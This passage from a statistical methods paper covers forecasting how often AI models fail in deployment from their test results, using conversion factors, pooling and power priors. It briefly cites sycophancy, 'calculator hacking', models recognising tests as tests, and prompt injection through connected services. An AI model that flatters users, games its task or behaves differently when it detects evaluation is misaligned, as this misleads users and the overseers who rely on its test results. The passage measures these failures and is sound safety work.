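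A compromise is to fit one slope to all eight categories while letting each keep its own β. The slope is 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.16, so a doubling of the test failure rate goes with a rise of about 17% in the deployed rate. This leaves a spread of 0.41, barely better than ignoring the test, but the small slope guards against very large errors. It forecasts 8.0 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing, much closer to the observed 11.4. Although the slope is estimated only from earlier models, knowing about the miss could bias someone toward choosing this method.

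A test that resembles real traffic may track deployed behavior more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of such messages, the score for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid ones. The conversion factor from test score to prevalence would therefore have fallen by only about 14% to 30%. This is one behavior in one release, and the test score may not be a simple failure rate, but the test and deployment results changed much more proportionally than any in the Challenging Prompts data.

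A developer can calculate a category's conversion factor only if it has measured that category's deployed rate before, and in that case it could use the old deployed rate as its forecast instead. It should compare how well the two forecasts would have done on its past releases. The factor is most useful for a failure that has test results but no deployment history, where the developer has to use a factor from other categories.

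### Partial pooling across categories

Partial pooling, which HIP-LLM uses for success rates, also works for conversion factors. Each category's average log factor moves toward the average of all categories, and it moves further if it is based on fewer releases. The weight on the category's own average is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*),

where *n* is the number of earlier releases with both rates, σ is the spread between releases within a category (0.65), and τ is the spread between the categories' true averages. The eight observed averages have a spread of 0.98, and removing the part due to having only three releases per category leaves a τ of about 0.91.

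| Earlier releases with both rates | Weight on the category's own factor | Transfer spread without pooling | Transfer spread with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no estimate | 1.17 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Suppose GPT-5 were the only model with both rates for violent wrongdoing. Its factor of 0.0196 is the highest in its column, probably partly by chance. Pooling lowers it to about 0.010. The next two models had factors of 0.0048 and 0.0119, so the pooled estimate would have been closer to both than GPT-5's own factor. With three releases, pooling barely changes the estimate or the spread.

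A category with no history gets the overall average of 0.0028, or about 1/360, with a transfer spread of 1.17. If a new model fails 5% of its test prompts for some new kind of harmful content, the forecast is 14 failures per 100,000 turns, with a 95% range of about 1.4 to 140. Even this range assumes that the new category resembles the other eight, which are all harmful content tested in the same way, so it would be a poor guide to a failure like calculator hacking.

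These eight categories give no reason to prefer the converted test result to a forecast that ignores the test. A developer that simply guessed the categories' typical deployed rate, 18 per 100,000, would have a spread of about 1.06. That is slightly smaller than the 1.17 for the converted test result, though the difference means little with only eight categories.

Pooling matters more for the spread than for the average. With only three releases, a category's own spread is nearly worthless, because the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Self-harm looked very stable, with factors between 0.0008 and 0.0011 and a spread of 0.20, but GPT-5.4's factor was almost three times the earlier average. A forecaster using self-harm's own spread would have been off by nearly five standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 using the pooled spread.

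### When old factors go stale

A conversion factor is tied to a particular test, grader and product, and all of these change. The data behind the calculations above are the clearest example. In its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI listed Challenging Prompts scores for three models, which Williams and colleagues used. Seven weeks later, in the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI published different scores for two of those models. The new scores for GPT-5.2 greatly change its conversion factors.

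| GPT-5.2 failure | Test rate, March | Test rate, April | Factor, March | Factor, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.0017 | 0.019 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 7.3% | 0.0085 | 0.0024 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 5.2% | 0.0080 | 0.0014 |

OpenAI says that it tests the latest versions of older models and that scores may vary slightly, but an elevenfold drop isn't slight. GPT-5.4's scores are identical in both cards in all nine categories. This suggests that the March card compared GPT-5.4's results on a new version of the test with older models' results on a previous version. The violence scores also support this. In March, the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are consistent with a set of 55 prompts, while GPT-5.4's is consistent with 65 but not with 55. In April, all three are consistent with 65.

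If that is right, the forecast's failure on non-violent wrongdoing was partly an artifact. In April, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had test failure rates of 1.0% and 0.7%, so GPT-5.4's perfect score was a small improvement rather than a huge one. Conversion factors based on the April scores would have forecast about 3 failures per 100,000 turns instead of 0.3. That is still too low, but by a factor of about 3 or 4 rather than nearly 40.

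The April scores also reduce the pooled spread of the factors between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from 0.70 to 0.33, although the deployed rates alone still vary slightly less, at 0.29. Two releases are too few to establish a transfer spread of 0.33, but changes in the test probably account for much of the 0.75. A developer can avoid this by keeping its old models and running them on the current prompts with the current grader before calculating any factors. If the grader has changed, the developer should also regrade stored samples of real traffic. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's test rates because OpenAI had changed its graders since the original card.

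Changes in category names and boundaries can be harder to spot. In its GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one test and warned that policies, graders and datasets change over time. But the card's merged-test scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to those models' April scores for hate alone. The row therefore probably mixes results from two tests, and a conversion factor fitted across it would be meaningless.

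Training can make a conversion factor invalid even when the test stays the same. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI's tests for this drew on the same data as the training, and OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.4 card that the results don't show how well a model resists new attacks. For attacks through connected services such as email, the test failure rate fell from 21.9% for GPT-5.1 to 0.2% for GPT-5.4. A constant factor would imply a 110-fold drop in failures in real use, which isn't credible. A developer that trains on a test needs a new one with prompts kept out of training, and can no longer use the old factor.

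Product changes can alter the deployed failure rate without altering the test rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous ChatGPT model on disallowed sexual content. However, OpenAI tests the model without its outer safeguards and applies an extra filter in the product, so a conversion factor estimated before the filter was added would overstate how much of this content reaches users. OpenAI also ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where most use occurs, so factors estimated from models that reason at length may not apply.

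The same update reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm with adversarial users. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in trials with real users, and it planned to investigate the disparity. The update doesn't give the size of the trials, and they may have been too small to detect a modest increase. A developer using a conversion factor from earlier releases would apparently have been wrong to raise its forecast in proportion to the test result.

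### Developers with no earlier release

A developer releasing its first model can get a factor from a small pilot. It gives the model to a limited group, grades a random sample of the replies, and divides the pilot's failure rate by the test failure rate. The pilot also measures the deployed rate directly, and even a small one can estimate it more precisely than the factor does. After *K* failures, the log-scale error from counting is roughly 1/√*K*, so 2 failures give about 0.7, similar to the transfer spread with three earlier releases, and 10 failures give about 0.3. At 18 failures per 100,000 turns, finding 10 would take around 56,000 graded turns. Pilot users may be unusually curious or careful, so the true error will be larger than the counting error.

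If a pilot isn't possible, the developer can run its own test on another company's model whose deployed rates are public. For example, if GPT-5.4 fails 10% of the developer's harassment prompts, dividing its deployed rate of 63.4 per 100,000 turns by 10% gives a factor of 0.0063. This factor reflects how hard the developer's test is, so it is better than the 0.0028 average, which applies only to tests about as hard as Challenging Prompts. But it assumes that the developer's users behave like ChatGPT's and that its grader uses the same definition of harassment as OpenAI's. The first assumption would be badly wrong for a coding assistant or a companion app.

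The developer can also replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, with the new model, which requires neither a conversion factor nor data from earlier releases. For an ordinary chatbot, this is probably a better starting point than a borrowed factor, given how close the WildChat forecasts came for OpenAI's models. For a product unlike any existing one, the developer will have to ask experts for the factor and accept a very wide prior.

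## Weighting test data with a power prior

After converting a test result, an analyst still has to decide how much it should count. A *power prior* controls this with one number, the discount weight a0. The biostatisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced it in 2000 as a way to use data from an old study when analyzing a new one. Drug trials often borrow data in similar ways. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes a phase 3 trial of a treatment for recurrent gut infections whose main analysis also drew on the phase 2 results. An AI developer can apply a power prior by treating the tests as the old study and deployment as the new one.

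The power prior multiplies an initial prior, usually a vague one, by the likelihood of the old data raised to the power a0:

prior(θ) ∝ (likelihood of θ given the test data)^a0 × initial prior(θ).

With *a*₀ = 0 the test has no influence, and with *a*₀ = 1 each test prompt counts as much as a real turn. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term per test result. Raising the likelihood to the power *a*₀ multiplies that sum by *a*₀, so *n*₀ results have about as much influence as *a*₀ × *n*₀ results in the same proportions. *hdbayes* (2025), a paper on a software package for these methods, calls *a*₀ × *n*₀ the number of observations the prior is worth.

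### Discounting the pseudo-counts

Suppose a test finds *x*₀ failures in *n*₀ prompts. The likelihood of a failure rate *p* is proportional to p^x₀ × (1−p)^(n₀−x₀), and raising it to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0. A Beta(a, b) initial prior then becomes

Beta(a + a0 × x₀, b + a0 × (n₀ − x₀)).

For a rate over an amount of use *t*₀, the likelihood is proportional to λ^x₀ × e^(−t₀λ), and a Gamma(k, t) initial prior becomes

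Gamma(k + a0 × x₀, t + a0 × t₀).

*BayesPPDSurv* (Shen, Psioda and Ibrahim, 2024) uses the gamma form for medical data, multiplying both the number of events and the patients' time at risk by a0.

a0 scales the failures and the trials equally, so their ratio stays the same. The table starts from the Jeffreys prior and applies four weights to the red team's 210 failures in 1,000 prompts.

| a0 | Prior | Mean | 95% range |
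|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(210.5, 790.5) | 21.0% | 18.6% to 23.6% |
| 0.1 | Beta(21.5, 79.5) | 21.3% | 13.9% to 29.7% |
| 0.01 | Beta(2.6, 8.4) | 23.6% | 4.8% to 51% |
| 0.001 | Beta(0.71, 1.29) | 35.5% | 0.4% to 92% |

Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.01 makes the range about nine times as wide but barely moves the mean. Cutting it further moves the mean toward 50%, the mean of the Jeffreys prior, and away from GPT-5.4's measured harassment rate of 0.06%, which is below all four ranges.

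A low weight therefore can't replace a conversion factor. In *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, Reznik (2026) derives that when the only unknown is a single rate, the old data should never count for more than 1/(2*D*) observations. *D* is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the old and new data-generating distributions differ. For rates of 21% and 0.0634%, *D* is 1.03, so even a million unconverted red-team prompts should count for about half an observation.

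In the gamma form, an analyst can convert a test result by changing the amount of use and keeping the number of failures the same. With a conversion factor of 1/300, 210 failures in 1,000 prompts become 210 failures in 300,000 real turns, or 70 per 100,000. Discounting then multiplies both 210 and 300,000 by a0, which widens the prior but keeps its mean at 70 per 100,000. Conversion has to come first because the right weight depends on how wrong the converted rate could still be.

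### Deriving the weight

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, connect a0 to a model in which the old and new studies measure related but different quantities. For a test and a deployment, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let θ₀ be the true average in the test and θ the true average in deployment. Both come from a normal distribution with variance τ² around a common mean that nobody knows. Their difference then has variance 2τ², with one τ² from each.
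2. The test has *n*₀ results, each with variance σ₀², so its observed average differs from θ₀ by a sampling error with variance σ₀²/*n*₀.
3. Before any deployment data arrive, θ therefore has a normal distribution centered on the test's observed average, with variance σ₀²/*n*₀ + 2τ².
4. A power prior with a flat initial prior is also normal with the same center, but its variance is σ₀²/(a0 × *n*₀).
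5. Setting the two variances equal and solving for a0 gives

a0 = 1 / (1 + 2τ²n₀/σ₀²).

If the test and deployment have the same true average, τ is 0 and the test gets full weight. Otherwise the weight falls as the test grows. Chen and Ibrahim consider this desirable because old data shouldn't dominate the result just because there is a lot of it.

Errors in converted failure rates are usually multiplicative, so the model fits them better on the log scale. The variance of the difference between the converted test rate and the deployed rate is then *s*², where *s* is the transfer spread, and it replaces 2τ². The logarithm of a rate estimated from *x*₀ failures has a sampling variance of about 1/*x*₀, which replaces σ₀²/*n*₀. This gives

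a0 = 1 / (1 + s²x₀),

and the test's worth in real failures is

a0 × x₀ = x₀ / (1 + s²x₀).

However many failures the test finds, its worth never exceeds 1/*s*².

If *s* is 0.65, the spread of OpenAI's conversion factors from one release to the next, five test failures get a weight of 0.32 and count as 1.6 real failures. If OpenAI's simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.4, 36.5 per 100,000, came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, the simulation produced about 73 failures. These would get a weight of 0.03 and count as 2.3 real failures, just under the ceiling of 2.4.

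Even a ceiling of 2.4 failures is too high, because the full transfer spread for a new release is 0.75, which lowers the ceiling to 1.8. For a category with no history, the spread is 1.17 and the ceiling falls to 0.7. A test could be worth 25 failures only if the spread were 0.2, which would put about two thirds of converted rates within a factor of 1.2 of the truth.

If the converted rate is about right, three real failures will outweigh the test data. Finding three takes about 5,000 graded turns at GPT-5.4's harassment rate and about 80,000 at its self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so test data stay useful for longer when failures are rare.

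The ceiling also makes sampling problems in the tests less important. In the earlier example of 100 prompts run 50 times each, clustering reduced 250 failures to the equivalent of about 14 independent ones. After conversion, 250 independent failures would count as 2.3 real ones, and 14 would count as 2.0.

### Checking the approximation

The derivation is exact for normal data with known variances. For other models, Chen and Ibrahim show only that it holds approximately when both data sets are large, and a prior worth two failures is far from large. When *k* is small, the log of a gamma variable with parameter *k* has a variance somewhat larger than 1/*k*. The exact variance is ψ′(*k*), where ψ′ is the trigamma function, available in most statistical software.

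There are two reasonable ways to do the calculation exactly. An analyst can find the gamma distribution whose log-scale variance is ψ′(*x*₀) + *s*². Or they can treat the conversion error as lognormal and find the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the converted rate, which gives

k = 1 / [(1 + 1/x₀) × e^(s²) − 1].

The table compares both with the simple formula, for *s* = 0.65.

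| Test failures | a0 from the formula | Worth from the formula | Worth, matching log-scale variance | Worth, matching mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 73 | 0.031 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 210 | 0.011 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The exact calculations disagree because a gamma distribution can't match a lognormal one in every respect. The formula's result falls between theirs in every row, and all three give a ceiling of two or three failures. The differences grow with the spread. For *s* = 1, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.0, the log-scale match gives 1.4, and the match of mean and variance gives 0.6.

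The approximation also remains close after the prior is updated on real data. Suppose the prior is centered on 50 failures per 100,000 turns, and graders then find 20 failures in 20,000 turns, or 100 per 100,000. The posterior mean is 90 per 100,000 with a gamma prior worth 2.4 failures, and 93 with a lognormal prior that has a median of 50 and a spread of 0.65.

The initial prior needs more care than usual because, when the test data get such a small weight, even a vague prior can noticeably shift the result. In the example with 210 failures, discounting leaves 2.3 failures in about 3,300 turns. Adding the Jeffreys half-failure would raise the center from 70 to 85 failures per 100,000 turns. If the test found any failures, starting the gamma form from zero pseudo-counts is better.

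### Other arguments for a ceiling

*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) reaches a limit of the same form by replacing the usual assumption that the observed data are exactly right with the assumption that they are slightly corrupted. This is approximately the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + *n*/α), so *n* observations never count for more than α observations.

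They illustrate this with an experiment whose true success rate is 50% but whose corrupted results show 51%. With enough data, an ordinary Bayesian analysis puts the probability that the true rate is 50% near zero. With α set to 1,250 to allow for errors of about two percentage points, the analysis favors 50% however much data is added, but still rejects it when the results show 56%.

Reznik instead looks for the weight that best predicts new data, scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a single unknown rate, the best weight is

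a0 = 1 / (2n₀D + 1),

which produces the limit of 1/(2*D*) observations. For rare failures, if the converted and deployed rates differ by a small amount δ on the log scale, *D* is roughly the failure rate times δ²/2. A sample of 1/(2*D*) observations then contains about 1/δ² failures. This is the same ceiling as before, with the actual error in place of its typical size.

Reznik checked the formula against exact calculations for success rates between 20% and 50%, and its weight was within about 11% of the best one. These rates are far higher than most deployed failure rates, so the check doesn't show how well the formula works for rare failures.

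Setting the weight too high does more harm than setting it too low by the same factor. By Reznik's approximation, a weight twice the best one lowers the probability given to the new data by about 14% on average, and a weight half the best one lowers it by about 9%. Reznik concludes that an order-of-magnitude estimate of *D* is enough. That seems too lenient, because the same approximation lowers the probability 28-fold for a weight ten times too large and only twofold for one ten times too small. For a large test the weight is proportional to 1/*s*², so underestimating the spread by a factor of three makes the weight about nine times too large, and an analyst who is unsure should discount the test data more.

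Reznik also finds that discounting all the old data predicts better than giving full weight to a random subset, so a developer shouldn't throw away test results to reach the right weight. Reznik's other finding is that a developer doesn't need to lower a0 as deployment data arrive, because ordinary updating already reduces the test's share of the total. This assumes that the deployed rate stays constant.

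### Choosing a weight before release

Chen and Ibrahim suggest calculating a guide value for a0 with their formula and then trying other values around it. They apply it to two trials of the HIV drug AZT, an older one with 823 patients and a newer one with 183. At the guide value of 0.415, the 95% interval for the treatment effect includes zero, but at full weight it doesn't, so whether the drug appears to work depends on the choice of weight.

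Chen and Ibrahim estimated the spread in that example using outcomes from both trials. A developer setting a prior before release has no new outcomes, but it can estimate the spread from earlier releases. This estimate is the best basis for a weight when the developer used the same test and grader for those releases.

*The Power Prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reviews several ways to choose a0 by how well the resulting model fits. All of these use the new study's data, so they cannot be used to set a prior before release. Another option is to treat a0 as uncertain and let deployment data inform it, but this makes no difference until those data arrive.

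Similarity scores can be calculated without outcome data. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups patients by their estimated probability of belonging to the new study, given characteristics such as age. Each group gets its own a0, based on how much the old and new studies overlap. A developer could do the same with the kind of classifier used for importance weights.

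For failure rates, though, a similarity score is a poor choice for a0. OpenAI's conventional tests would score close to zero because GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly all of them as tests, yet a test with unusual prompts can still have a stable conversion factor. The score also doesn't shrink as the test grows. With a score of 0.5, 210 failures would count as 105, and 21,000 would count as 10,500. Similarity is more useful for deciding which past releases or test suites should inform the spread.

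Experts can also supply the weight, but asking them for a0 directly is risky. Someone who thinks a red-team result is "about half relevant" might choose 0.5. With 210 failures, that weight implies a transfer spread of 0.07, or 95% confidence that the conversion is accurate to within about 14%. A better question is by what factor the converted rate could be wrong. If an expert is 95% sure that the converted rate is accurate to within a factor of 4, the spread is ln(4)/1.96, or 0.71, and the ceiling is therefore 2.0 failures.

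The analyst should check how much the answer depends on the weight, however it was chosen. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend trying several values of a0, including 0 and 1. The next table shows results for such a range, along with three weights based on transfer spreads. The test data are the 210 converted failures, centered on 70 per 100,000 turns, and the deployment data are 10 failures that graders found in 50,000 real turns, or 20 per 100,000.

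| Choice | a0 | Worth in failures | Posterior mean, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 | 210 | 63 |
| Half weight | 0.5 | 105 | 58 |
| Quarter weight | 0.25 | 53 | 50 |
| Spread of 0.4 | 0.029 | 6.1 | 27 |
| Spread of 0.65 | 0.011 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Spread of 1.17 | 0.0035 | 0.7 | 21 |
| No weight | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Varying the spread is more informative than varying a0. Over the plausible range of spreads, the estimate only varies from 21 to 27. Evenly spaced values of a0 make the estimate look very sensitive, because it jumps from 20 to 50 between the two lowest weights. But a weight of 0.25 would require a spread of 0.12, which is much smaller than any in OpenAI's record.

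### Several test suites

A developer usually has more than one test for the same kind of failure, such as a red-team exercise, a fixed list of prompts and a simulation. The power prior extends to several data sets by giving each its own weight and multiplying the discounted likelihoods. In the gamma form, the analyst converts each data set with its own factor, then adds the discounted failures and the discounted amounts of use. Both Chen and colleagues and *hdbayes* describe the version with one weight per data set.

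Calculating a weight for each suite separately and then adding the weights overstates the evidence, because the suites' conversion errors are not independent. With a spread of 0.65, for example, this method would count five large suites as 5 × 2.4, or about 12 real failures. All five are compared with the same deployment, so if this release has an unusually high deployed rate for reasons that none of the tests capture, all five forecasts will be too low.

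Chen and Ibrahim's model for several data sets accounts for this. The deployed rate's own departure from the common mean enters every suite's error, which gives any two errors a correlation of 0.5. For *L* large suites with the same spread and a correlation *r* between their errors, the total worth is

L / (s² × [1 + (L − 1)r]).

With *r* = 0.5, this is the total that their formula gives for large data sets. The table uses *s* = 0.65.

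| Large test suites | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Under Chen and Ibrahim's model, even an unlimited number of suites is worth only twice as much as one. If the five suites are equally good, each should contribute about 0.8 failures to the total of 3.9.

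The correlation will be higher than 0.5 if the suites share prompts or graders. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts and its deployment simulation both draw on production conversations, and Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards. Both forecasts will miss any new type of request that neither source contains, and both will understate the rate of actual harm if a shared grader fails to detect one form of harassment.

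A developer with several releases can estimate the correlation by comparing the suites' past errors. With only three or four releases, that estimate will be rough, so it is safer to assume a high correlation. If the same prompts appear in two suites, the analyst should remove the duplicates first, because they add no new results.

Adding up counts also gives odd results when suites disagree. Suppose two suites are each weighted to count as one failure, and their converted rates are 10 and 500 per 100,000 turns. The first contributes one failure in 10,000 turns and the second one failure in 200, so the combined rate is 2 in 10,200, or about 20 per 100,000. The midpoint on a log scale is about 71 per 100,000. The suite with the low rate dominates because its single failure comes with 50 times as many turns. Averaging the log rates avoids this, but a 50-fold disagreement suggests that at least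 one conversion factor is wrong and that the spread should be wider.

### Whether a0 means anything

A common objection to the power prior is that a0 has no direct meaning. Nobody can observe it, and it is neither the probability that the test is relevant nor the share of test prompts that resemble real ones. A weight of 0.03 is about right for 73 failures with a spread of 0.65, but far too low for 5 failures and far too high for 10,000. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a0 as the only part of the prior that requires a subjective choice, but that choice can completely change the result.

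The hierarchical model addresses much of this. It makes a0 a function of the number of test failures and the transfer spread, and a developer can check the spread against past releases. Two analysts can consult that record if they disagree about whether converted rates are usually within a factor of 2 or a factor of 5, whereas they would have little to go on if they disagreed directly about whether a0 should be 0.01 or 0.1.

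An analyst who knows the spread could use a lognormal prior directly, without a0. The main reason to use a0 is convenience, since updating a gamma prior takes only addition and its weight, measured in failures, is easy to compare with incoming data. The analyst should settle the spread first and then calculate a0 from it.

The formula assumes that the spread is known and that the new release resembles the earlier ones. When those assumptions are wrong, even a prior worth 2.4 failures can keep the estimate far from the observed rate. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and a gamma prior centered there and worth 2.4 failures is equivalent to about 140,000 turns of use. If graders then found 35 failures in 100,000 real turns, which is close to the rate OpenAI measured, the posterior mean would still be only 16 per 100,000.

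## Priors that lose weight when deployment data disagree

It is safer to write down before release how the prior will lose weight if deployment data disagree with it. An analyst who found calculator hacking at 35 per 100,000 turns, and whose prior still held the estimate at 16, would be tempted to discard the prior after seeing the outcome. A developer that decides this late could keep reassuring test results and discard the others, with a plausible reason each time.

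The FDA calls using a fixed a0 *static discounting*, because the old data get the same weight regardless of the new data. In *dynamic discounting*, the weight depends on how well the old and new data agree. The normalized power prior, robust mixture prior and commensurate prior all work this way.

### Giving the discount weight its own distribution

The *normalized power prior* treats a0 as unknown. The analyst gives it a distribution, usually a beta, and the deployment data then update a0 and the failure rate θ together:

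prior(θ, a0) = [(likelihood of θ given the test data)^a0 × initial prior(θ) / C(a0)] × prior(a0).

C(a0) is the integral of the numerator over all values of θ. Dividing by it makes the part in brackets a proper probability distribution for every a0.

The original version left out C(a0), and Ye, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* why this goes wrong. Analysts can write the likelihood of the same data with different constants in front, and without C(a0) the constant affects the answer. For the red team's 210 failures in 1,000 prompts, one analyst might write p^210 × (1−p)^790, while another multiplies this by the number of orders in which 210 failures can occur. If both start with uniform distributions for the failure rate and a0, the first gets a mean a0 of about 0.0015 and the second about 0.14, before any deployment data arrive. Dividing by C(a0)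 cancels the constant. Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, had already shown that estimating a0 without C(a0) was inappropriate.

The corrected version has a different limitation. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, prove that even perfect agreement can move a Beta(p, q) distribution on a0 only to about Beta(p + ½, q). For normally distributed estimates, the argument is short:

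1. For a given a0, the prior for θ is normal and centered on the test estimate, with variance σ₀²/a0, where σ₀ is the standard error of the test.
2. Deployment gives a second estimate with standard error σ. Before seeing it, the analyst expects it to fall around the test estimate with variance σ² + σ₀²/a0.
3. If the two estimates turn out to be identical, the probability density of that result is proportional to 1/√(σ² + σ₀²/a0).
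4. With unlimited deployment data, σ shrinks to zero and the density becomes proportional to √a0.
5. Multiplying the Beta(p, q) density by √a0 adds one half to the exponent of a0, which gives Beta(p + ½, q).

Pawel and colleagues show that the result also holds approximately for counts of successes and failures. Perfect agreement thus favors a0 = 1 over a0 = 0.25 by a factor of only two, however many turns the developer grades. The mean of a uniform distribution on a0 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In a real example from Pawel and colleagues, two trials of the same pair of drugs for a gut infection had risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, and the distribution of a0 barely moved.

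The parameter a0 describes how far test and deployment results usually drift apart. One test and one deployment give a single comparison, which provides little evidence about a0 because a close match could be luck. Grading another million turns measures that one gap more precisely, but only more releases can add new comparisons.

Ye and colleagues proved that the most probable value of a0 is close to 1 when the data agree and the prior on a0 doesn't slope downward. This result and the earlier one are both correct, because a distribution can peak at 1 and still put substantial probability on much lower values. Beta(1.5, 1), for example, peaks at 1 but has 35% of its probability below 0.5.

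Disagreement has a stronger effect. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) prove in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that the weight a0 goes to zero as both data sets grow if there is any fixed gap between the two results. But a0 can fall slowly. Pawel and colleagues calculate that when the deployed rate is known exactly and is three test standard errors from the test rate, the distribution of a0 is still spread around a peak near 0.1.

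The developer's choice of starting distribution for a0 therefore matters a great deal. A uniform distribution has a mean of 0.5, so 210 test failures count as 105 on average, with only a 1% chance that they count as fewer than 2.4. To match the transfer spread of 0.65 in OpenAI's record, the distribution has to be concentrated near 0.01. Beta(1, 90) would do, since it makes the test count as 2.3 failures on average. If the deployment data then agreed perfectly with the test, the distribution would become roughly Beta(1.5, 90), and the average would rise to 3.4 failures.

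Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing a0 from outside knowledge, or giving it a distribution concentrated on high values if the analyst expects good agreement. They also mention an empirical Bayes method, which sets a0 to the value that makes the new data most probable. This method permits full pooling, but it can also give a test full weight after one lucky match. *Optimal Priors* addresses this by having the analyst name the largest discrepancy they would tolerate. A program then finds the beta distribution that best balances borrowing under perfect agreement against discounting at that discrepancy. This distribution is often quite different from a uniform one.

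A developer with several releases can do better by putting the distribution on the transfer spread instead, because its earlier releases provide evidence about the spread. When the data are normal, *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula for converting such a distribution into one on a0.

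### Mixing in a vague component

A *robust mixture prior* allows for the possibility that the test result is simply irrelevant. It combines the test-based prior with a vague one:

prior(λ) = w × test-based prior(λ) + (1 − w) × vague prior(λ).

The analyst chooses the share *w* before release. When deployment data arrive, each component updates separately, and the shares change according to how well each component predicted the data. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, give the rule:

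updated w = w × m₁ / [w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂],

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the test-based and vague components gave to the observed result. For a gamma prior with parameters *k* and *t*, the probability of *r* failures in *T* turns is

m = Γ(k+r) / (Γ(k) × r!) × (t/(t+T))^k × (T/(t+T))^r,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Suppose the test-based prior is Gamma(2.4, 4800), which has a mean of 50 failures per 100,000 turns and carries as much information as 2.4 observed failures. The analyst gives it a share of 80% and gives the other 20% to Gamma(0.5, 100), which carries as much information as half a failure. This second prior has a mean of 500 per 100,000 and a 95% range from about 0.5 to 2,500. The developer then grades 20,000 turns, in which the test-based prior implies about 10 failures.

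If there are 10 failures, the probability of that result is 0.0535 under the test-based component and 0.0118 under the vague one. The test-based component's updated share is 0.8 × 0.0535 / (0.8 × 0.0535 + 0.2 × 0.0118), or 95%. If there are 100 failures, the probabilities are about 5 in a billion under the test-based component and 0.0024 under the vague one, so the test-based share falls to nearly zero.

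| Failures in 20,000 turns | Updated share of the test-based prior | Estimate from the test-based prior alone (per 100,000) | Estimate from the mixture (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (as forecast) | 95% | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 88% | 90 | 92 |
| 30 | 66% | 131 | 138 |
| 50 | 7% | 211 | 248 |
| 100 (ten times the forecast) | 0.0008% | 413 | 500 |

The share can drop to 0.8% within the first 2,000 turns if they contain 10 failures instead of the expected one. But the estimates in the last two columns are never very far apart, because the data outweigh a prior worth 2.4 failures fairly easily even without the mixture. The mixture matters more for a stronger prior. If the test-based prior were worth 10 failures, 100 observed failures would give an estimate of 275 without the vague component and 500 with it.

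A vague component in the prior also matters when the forecast is very wrong. In the calculator hacking example, giving 20% of the prior to a component worth half a failure and centered on ten times the forecast would have raised the estimate from 16 to 34 per 100,000.

### Choosing the share and the vague component

The FDA says the shares can be read as the probability that each data source applies, so a developer can check them against its past forecasts. In the example, the vague component puts 32% of its probability above 500 per 100,000, so a 20% share implies a 6% chance that the deployed rate is more than ten times the forecast. One of OpenAI's 60 simulated forecasts was too low by a factor of 21. If no other forecast was more than ten times too low, a share of about 5% would fit that record better. Even with a 5% vague share, 100 failures in 20,000 turns would reduce the weight on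 the test-based prior to less than 0.01%.

Making the vague component as vague as possible is a mistake. A component that spreads its probability over a huge range assigns very little to any particular result, so the test-based prior outweighs it even after predicting badly. Statisticians call this *Lindley's paradox*. If the vague component in the example were worth a thousandth of a failure instead of half a failure, with the same mean, then 50 failures would leave 94% of the weight on the test-based prior instead of 7%. Weru and colleagues note that analysts often avoid the problem by making the vague component worth a single observation. They also find that where the component is centered can strongly affect the errors. The effect is modest in the example, where centering it on 50 instead of 500 raises the test-based prior's weight after 50 failures from 7% to 18%.

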